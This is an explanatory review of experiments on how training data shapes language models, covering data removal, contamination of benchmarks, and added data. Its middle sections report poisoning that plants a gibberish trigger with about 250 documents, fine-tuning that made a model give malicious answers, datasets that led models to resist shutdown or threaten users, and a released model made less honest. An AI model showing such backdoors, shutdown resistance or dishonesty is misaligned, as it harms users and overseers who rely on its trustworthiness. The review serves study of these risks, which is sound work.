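Retraining experiments need averages over several runs because even two models trained on the same data differ by chance. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one run with the texts being studied and one without them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a 2-point effect could easily be luck. Averaging four runs on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points, which makes the same effect fairly convincing. Repeating runs is expensive, and Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, did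 not do it.

Researchers who delete text also have to decide what to put in its place. If they add nothing, the retrained model has less text to learn from and may be worse at everything for that reason. If they add other text, the model may learn something useful from it. Repeating some of the remaining text keeps the amount constant but gives those passages more weight. Because each choice can affect the results, a good study includes a control model trained on data from which the same amount of text was deleted at random.

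The computation needed for training limits these experiments. It is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together, so it grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at a billion weights takes as much computation as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Researchers therefore remove or add whole categories of text rather than single documents, mostly in small models. They can also save computation by changing the data only for the last part of a run, or only in fine-tuning.

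Outside researchers depend on a few families of models with open training data for these experiments. EleutherAI's Pythia, from 2023, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the full corpus and one on a copy without near-duplicates, so researchers can compare the two without training their own. Pythia's makers also resumed training from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) on text with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, and the altered models generally showed less gender bias.

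The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models with their corpus, training code and many checkpoints. Its DataDecide models, released in 2025, are the family best suited to comparing the effects of different training data. The institute trained them on 25 corpora that differ in their sources and filtering, using model sizes of up to a billion parameters and three random seeds.

### Removing a construction, and removing hazardous knowledge

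In 2024 Misra and Mahowald studied how models learn a rare English pattern, seen in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural noun instead of the usual singular. They removed every sentence containing the pattern from a corpus of about 100 million words and trained small models on the rest. These models still preferred the correct word order to scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days" more often than chance. When the researchers also removed related patterns that pair "a" with a plural, such as "a few days", models trained on the remaining text did worse.

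The models had therefore learned the construction partly from sentences that didn't contain it. Searching the corpus for "a beautiful five days" would have found only some of the sources, and deleting those sentences would have weakened the skill without removing it. Attribution studies have hinted at similar influences, but here the drop after the second removal shows that the related sentences mattered.

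A safety researcher may want the opposite result, a model that can't work out what its training data left out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining corpus and trained models of 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

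This result bears on whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. A single worked example often restored most of the hidden skill in the password-locked models. The filtered models needed far more, as expected if the knowledge was missing rather than hidden. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or a search tool retrieves. A larger model might also reconstruct more from harmless texts on related subjects, much as the small models did with grammar, and an experiment on models with 6.9 billion weights can't rule that out.

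### Removing everything after 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) removed far more data. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin learned from 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, according to its project page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*.

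Levine and colleagues tested whether a model with almost no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They gave pairs of old-text and web-text models of increasing size 100 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This standard is lenient because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the problem 63% of the time.

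The web-trained models did far better, as expected, since web text includes code. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with size. Their correct programs were all either simple one-liners, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes messages in a shift cipher and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

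Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. A less generous explanation is that a model that copies code with small variations will sometimes produce the right variation in 100 attempts. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by checking how often talkie changes the correct sign compared with other characters, and whether it can invert functions that need more than one edit.

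A later experiment measured how much the missing code mattered once both models had been fine-tuned in the same way. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fine-tuned talkie and its web-trained twin on the same 100,000 records of an agent doing software work. The developer then tested both on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix problems in real software.

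| Model after fine-tuning | Average share of tasks solved | Approximate number of tasks | Number of test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 4.48% | 20 | 5 |
| Web-trained twin | 5.75% | 26 | 3 |

The results of single test runs varied by 0.7 to 1 percentage point, so the difference may be real but is small. Talkie's pretraining contained almost no code, so fine-tuning must have taught it nearly all the Python it used. This is a very clear case of fine-tuning teaching a skill instead of revealing one. But both scores are very low, and web pretraining might give a much larger advantage on tasks that neither model could solve.

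### What the gap between the twins means

On standard benchmarks, talkie scored lower than its twin on average. The two were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic, and the clearest gap was in knowledge. Some questions were unfair to talkie because they concerned things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The other half is harder to explain, because the two corpora differ in more than their dates. Software converted talkie's entire corpus from scanned pages, and the resulting text could be very messy. Much of one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is a jumble of symbols and broken words. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised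 this to 70%. Newer conversion software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

The two corpora also cover different subjects, which is why talkie-lm warns users to be careful about comparing the twins. To isolate the effect of the period, a researcher could add typical scanning errors to the web text and match the corpora by subject. Without such controls, the remaining gap doesn't show that people wrote less informative text before 1931.

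The removal was also incomplete. Modern documents sometimes carry the wrong date, and old books often have later introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks matter most for claims about forecasting or invention. If talkie described a device invented in 1935, a researcher would have to check whether a stray document in the corpus had mentioned it.

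Measurements of how well talkie predicts text suggest that the cutoff worked for most of the corpus. Levine and colleagues tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, with the sharpest decline for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several historical models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where a lower number means better prediction. Talkie needed 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text. An average like this can't rule out that a particular later fact leaked into the training data.

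Post-training exposed talkie to more modern influences. Levine and colleagues wrote the first set of training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Experiments on the effect of the old corpus should therefore use the pretrained model where possible.

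Even talkie doesn't represent a single moment, because its corpus spans about a century. In tests for *Chronologic* (2026), it was only modestly good at matching the style of a requested decade. The corpus probably contains more text from the later years, so talkie's nineteenth-century prose tends to sound too modern. Choosing what goes into a corpus doesn't ensure that the model learns the distinctions within it.

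Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight version as one of the largest models of its kind. That size limits what the experiment can show about whether a model can go beyond its training data. Talkie's failure to write longer programs might be due to its data or its modest general ability, although comparing it with its web-trained twin helps to separate the two causes.

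### Adding a small amount of data

Addition experiments usually need much less text than removal experiments, and some show surprisingly large effects. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues added documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

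In these experiments, the effect of the planted documents depended on their number and hardly at all on their share of the corpus, so a larger corpus did little to dilute them, though developers had reason to expect it would. Spot checks are therefore nearly useless. If 250 of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data were harmful, a random sample of a million would contain, on average, 0.08 harmful documents. The planted behaviour was very simple, though, and a complicated one might need more documents or depend more on model size.

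Fine-tuning experiments have shown that narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both experiments, so the effect came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

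Later that year Betley's group trained a model on another narrow dataset, outdated names for birds, and found that it behaved in other conversations as though it were in the nineteenth century.

Cloud and colleagues, also in 2025, showed that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Preferences for other animals and broad misalignment spread in the same way. The effect mostly vanished when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the lists carried a pattern that only a closely related model could pick up.

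These experiments are artificial, but developers have met the problem in practice. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which ordinary-looking data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. The problem came to light after the model's release, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8.

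### Can people find such data by reading it?

Until 2026, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to build a collection of 6,575. Each has about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers and made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or talking like someone from the nineteenth century. A model trained on one dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

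The researchers used a model with 1.7 billion weights to find the datasets, then trained five other models on each one. These five came from two families and had 1 to 14 billion weights. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five models. This suggests that many side effects come mainly from the data, unlike the effect in the owl experiment, which depended on a shared base model. If so, someone might be able to predict these side effects before training.

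Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read a selection of 64 datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four researchers who missed an obvious example. The other 21 were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. Chance was this high because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours, and any of these counted as correct. Participants could open every row and took a median of 2.6 minutes over each dataset. They also tended to recognise when they were unsure, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their errors.

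The best language model in the study, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was right in 86% of trials. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 67% of the datasets caused the same behaviour, resisting shutdown, and the model usually gave that answer when it did not name the behaviour that the dataset had been built for. Someone who gave that answer every time would have been right in about two thirds of trials, more often than the average researcher.

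| Who predicted | Right about any behaviour the data caused | Right about the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Best language model | 86% | 57% |

The second measure gives a clearer comparison, and the language model still did much better than the researchers. Larger language models were not consistently better at the task than smaller ones.

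The results from this collection may not generalise far. The search favoured data that readers would find innocent, so the 63% doesn't measure how often experts would miss a problem in a typical dataset. Many of the side effects were modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. This is partly to be expected, because in a search through thousands of candidates, some will pass by luck. The datasets are also tiny compared with those developers use, and the other data in a larger dataset might weaken the effect.

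Reading the training data is a weak safeguard. It can catch a document that openly recommends something harmful, but it gives little protection against effects that come from the character the data implies the assistant has, or from a statistical pattern across many harmless examples. Anyone who reads the top documents in an attribution ranking and tries to guess why they mattered faces the same problem.

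A developer can get better evidence by training a small model on the new data before using the data in a large one. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 82% of the datasets that affected the model with 1.7 billion weights also affected one with 14 billion. Trial runs on the small model would therefore have given useful warnings about most of these datasets. But the search kept only datasets that affected the small model, so the figure doesn't measure how often data affect only the large one. The side effects least predictable to the language models were also the least likely to appear in all five other models (53%, compared with 84% of the most predictable ones).

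The developer also has to choose the right behaviour to test. Someone who trains a model on business advice may check that advice but not whether the model has become less honest. Automated searches for unexpected behaviour could help, especially if they compare the model before and after the new training.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people rely on. Their value for larger models depends on whether a change in the data has similar effects at different sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) by training models of several sizes on each of ten corpora. Six corpora each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms had chosen the text for the other four. They measured each model's loss on six sets of test text to see whether the corpora that were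 best for small models were also best for models with 760 million weights, the largest their computing budget allowed.

Changing the training corpus mostly affected small and large models in similar ways. Across corpora, the losses of models with 57 million weights were highly correlated with those of the large models, although the small models used 175 times less computation. The correlation held even on some tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, because loss can improve before accuracy does.

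Models with 40 million weights were less reliable. They tracked the large models well on four of the six tests but less well on TriviaQA, which tests trivia, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. The small models matched the large ones on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions but on fewer SQuAD questions. Small runs are thus more useful for comparing the overall quality of corpora than for explaining why a model got a particular answer right.

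Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training data for the large one. The selected data worked much better than random data. Selections made using a small model with about a quarter of the large model's training computation worked nearly as well as those made using a full-size model. The benefit began to shrink when the small model used less computation than that.

High correlations across very different corpora are fairly easy to get, because a corpus that suits a test badly is likely to be bad for models of every size. Developers more often have to choose between two similar versions of a corpus. DataDecide, which includes comparisons of this kind, found that results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a model with a billion weights about 80% of the time. That is useful for choosing which experiments to run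 next, but a one-in-five chance of error is high for a decision about an expensive training run.

Lourie and colleagues strongly defend small experiments on model design but are more doubtful about small experiments on data. When the training data stay the same, models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, so a researcher can compare two architectures by loss alone. This no longer works when the data change, because a model trained only on standard contracts might predict contracts extremely well and know little about anything else.

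Khaddaj and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring every model's loss on the same test text. But developers usually care about performance on tasks, and Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. They conclude that small experiments on data can predict large-scale results only to a limited extent. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Khaddaj and colleagues show that small models can often rank corpora for a model with 760 million weights, while Lourie and colleagues doubt that anyone can forecast the abilities of a much larger model.

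Lourie and colleagues also found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which could distort any small comparison. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers train two small models on different corpora with the same settings, and those settings happen to suit one corpus better, they may mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of the data. They can avoid this by tuning the settings separately for each corpus, but that requires many more runs. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law.

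### Learning from models that already exist

Researchers can avoid training models themselves by comparing ones that already exist. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They recorded each model's size, amount of training text, architecture and data mix, and trained a regression model to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks from these features. Including architecture and data mix improved the predictions by 3% to 28% over using size and amount of text alone.

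Many developers had published little about their data, so Liu and colleagues also estimated the mix of training data from the models' output. They had each model generate thousands of passages without a prompt, then used a language model to sort the passages into categories such as web text, code and books. Among models with known data, the share of web-like passages correlated at 0.92 with the true share of web text. Outsiders can use this method to roughly estimate the makeup of an undisclosed corpus, but not to determine whether it contained any particular document.

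In the regression across 92 models, a share of 15% to 25% code in the training data seemed to give the best balance between language tasks and programming, and models trained on more web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness. But the models differ in many ways at once. A developer who includes more code may also filter text more carefully or choose better training settings, and the regression can adjust only for recorded differences. The finding about code is more credible because controlled experiments had already shown that some code helps with certain kinds of reasoning. The link between web text and truthfulness is a good candidate for a retraining experiment, in which two models would differ only in how much web text they were trained on.

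## Do scores show ability or exposure to the test material?

A few hundred planted documents can change how a model behaves, regardless of the size of the training corpus, so stray test questions might also change its scores. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in benchmark scores comes from this exposure. Some take rising scores as evidence of growing ability, while others point out that a larger corpus is more likely to contain the test, and that training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020 (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*).

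A case from 2023 helps explain why people suspect that models have seen test problems in training. OpenAI reported excellent results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that an outside check found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to zero.

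### Degrees of exposure

Test questions can reach a model's training data in several ways. Someone may post them online, where a developer's software collects them. The designers may have built the test from pages that were already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Testers also send their questions to a company's servers when they evaluate its model, and the company may keep them for later training.

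The effect on the score depends on how close the training text comes to the test item.

| Degree of exposure | What the training data contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The item itself | A logic puzzle from the test, word for word |
| Semantic duplicate | Different wording that teaches what is needed to solve the item | The same programming exercise with other names and other code |
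| Practice on the format | Other questions of the same kind | Thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams |

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model, contains a different function that does the same job. Unlike earlier studies, they also count training problems that are more general than the test item.

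### What word filters catch

Developers usually look for exact copies of test questions by searching for runs of words that also appear in the training data. In 2020, OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI instead flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. It then compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the unflagged items.

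In a quarter of the benchmarks, the filter flagged more than half of the items, yet most scores hardly changed when OpenAI left those items out. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the filter flagged 29% of items, and the score on the rest was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop, so the flagged items may just have been easier. The filter also raised many false alarms. In three reading tests, it flagged over 90% of items because the passages were in the corpus, but the questions and answers were missing from the corpus in every case OpenAI inspected.

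A filter like this can easily miss a reworded question. A 100-word question contains 88 overlapping runs of 13 words, and changing every thirteenth word, seven in all, alters every run. The comparison with unflagged items assumes that contamination helps only with the contaminated items. If training on some of a benchmark's items also helps a model with the others, both scores rise and the comparison shows no difference.

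### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the passages closest to each test item. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs that Flash flagged.

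They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of Codeforces problems, but none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The data used in Olmo's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this mistake.

The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed up to 30% of the less direct duplicates. But false matches could make the figures too high. With 500 candidates per problem, an error rate of only 0.3% per pair would give about 78% of problems at least one false match. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, so the Codeforces figure depends heavily on the second judge. False matches matter much less for MBPP, where about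 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

The researchers also ran developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: runs of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: matches of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
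| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A developer can therefore apply a standard filter in good faith and still leave nearly all of these duplicates in the training data.

### How much duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly written semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions. They then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. The table gives percent accuracy on the practised half, then the other half, separated by a slash. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it shows one of several kinds of semantic duplicate.

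| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, while the control score stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A check like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-3 would not have detected this, since both halves improved by similar amounts. Fine-tuning on texts that were close in meaning but not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score.

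The controls are weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control, a set of detective stories where guessing gives about 24%, so it might not have detected a modest improvement in reasoning. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Olmo was also trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model, not just the test items. Solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains on MuSR, so Olmo may partly have learned a better way to reason about such stories.

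MBPP is an exception, because training on semantic duplicates of its exercises raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by almost 12 points. Flattening a list is a common exercise for people learning Python, and a model that has learned from many such functions may simply be better at Python. For elementary skills like this, exposure to the test material is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

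### Duplicates at a realistic rate

The corpus search suggested that about 4 in 10,000 training texts are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of this rate by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. They fine-tuned three models on this mixture and, for comparison, on the original examples.

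After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates outscored the comparison models on MuSR items that had no duplicates in the mixture. The gap was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 (both Qwen models are from the Chinese company Alibaba). Olmo's result is the least convincing because it showed no detectable gap after five passes, while the Qwen models showed a clear one. The Olmo comparison model's accuracy also fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. Measured against the earlier figure, Olmo's gain would be only 5 points.

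The "realistic" rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises turn up wherever people share code, but the experiment applied it to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data searched. Because all 125 items had duplicates at once, 5% of the fine-tuning data concerned a single benchmark. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on items they don't match, but it doesn't show how many points of any released model's score came from such duplicates.

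Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their results to dismiss language models' abilities. They conclude that exposure accounts for part of the gains on benchmarks, but they do not claim that the gains are imaginary. They also caution against assuming that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could examine it only because its makers publish their training data.

### Practice on the kind of test

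A model can improve at a test without training on its items or duplicates of them. Some developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, rewrite documents to resemble exam questions, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call these practices "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of this training than others.

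They examined 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, using the formula

accuracy = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the point on the log scale where models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. So *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

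To correct for unequal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same amount of practice material before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests. Older models gained the most, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

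The researchers also checked whether practice could create such a lead. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the same data and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, nearly all of the lead disappeared.

Memorised questions are a less likely explanation for newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had a significant lead when testers listed the possible answers as options, as MMLU does, but not when testers compared the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question. If newer models had memorised the questions, they would probably have led in both formats.

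The correction also affects abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. With more training on the task, smaller models began to score above chance, and the apparent jump gradually disappeared. This happened even on MMLU, where changing the scoring rule had not been enough to remove the jump.

The evidence that practice distorts comparisons is strong, but it doesn't make the newer models' lead worthless. Working through 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of a test. If all the models are given the same extra training and their scores converge, some of them may still have known more beforehand. Someone who plans to use a model without further training benefits from whatever practice it has already had. Scores corrected for practice are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether one developer's methods achieve more with the same computing power.

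### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model could fix problems in real software. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests from the project's history check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

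Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not specify. If a model could not pass any of the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, its highest possible score would be about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

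Some models had learned information about the test tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of this parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its ID.

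This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because a model that remembers a solution may also be able to work it out. OpenAI did not estimate how much scores would fall without the exposure. The flawed tests probably made exposure more helpful, since a model that had seen the original fix could supply details that nobody could infer from the description.

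A model can also find the answer during the test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", Epoch prevents this by blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. A model can still remember the fix if it saw it in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because questioning models about it had revealed fewer and milder signs of exposure. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected that many of the benchmark's tests barely checked the required function. One test rejected correct solutions because the designers had copied it from a version of the project that still contained a bug.

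OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, and OpenAI's software-assisted review judged 200 to be broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Many of these passes may be due to tests that were too lenient, and some may be due to lucky guesses or exposure to the test material. A tester can't tell which without checking each task.

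### Fresh, private and rewritten tests

Testers can reduce exposure by using questions written after the model's training data were collected. This works until developers train the next model on newer data. Some testers therefore add new questions to their benchmarks regularly, but this costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Modern test questions are also unlikely to appear in the training data of Talkie, a model trained almost entirely on text from before 1931.

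Keeping questions private protects them for longer, but outsiders must then rely on the organisation that holds them to judge their quality. Public text may also contain the same questions in different words. For example, if an expert writes a new exercise about flattening a list, thousands of people have already solved the same problem.

Rewording a public question protects against memorised strings, but not against training on semantic duplicates, which teaches a model to answer the question however it is worded. To address this, the tester has to change what the solution requires, as in the counterfactual tasks with arithmetic in base 9. Zhou and colleagues' rating of how unusual a question is could help testers choose questions with fewer similar examples in the training data, though the rating is based on the question itself, not on a search of the corpus.

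Some benchmark designers mark their files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to filter the files out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the file. The string doesn't help when people copy the questions without it, which they often do.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. A gain on only the main benchmark would suggest shallow generalisation. The model must already score well above chance on the control, a condition that their MuSR experiment didn't meet. They also suggest that researchers release a small model trained to recognise semantic duplicates, which developers could use in place of word filters.

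### Unpublished problems

Good results on new problems are the best evidence that scores reflect ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numbers that a model is very unlikely to guess, and as far as the researchers knew, none was public when they ran the test.

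OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it, in one run each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, 49 successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 89%, which is still very high.

The researchers can't completely rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their own problems. Many of the problems also adapt a calculation from a published paper, and the models had evidently learned this literature well, since they could often use its formulas without looking them up. One problem required the models to redo a published calculation, changing the universe from five dimensions to four. Two weaker models applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the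 wrong answer, while Astra adapted the formulas correctly and solved the resulting equations.

The published paper might count as a semantic duplicate under a broad definition, because it supplies the main insight. But a physicist who adapted its method correctly would still get credit for doing physics. Whether such a result shows ability or exposure therefore depends partly on how much we expect a model to do beyond what it has read. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can apply known methods to new cases, but much weaker evidence that it could invent a method.

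CritPt, which Epoch AI describes as a set of 71 unpublished challenges from more than 50 physicists, was very hard for earlier models. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the best models in an early evaluation, scored only 9.1%. The two tests differ too much for a comparison of their scores to measure progress, but the low early result shows that broad knowledge of physics papers was not enough to do well on CritPt.

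ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments whose workings it has to discover. Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The foundation behind the test said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results are hard to attribute to memorised answers, although practice on similar games might have helped.

### Problems that no one had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that no one has solved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups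 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

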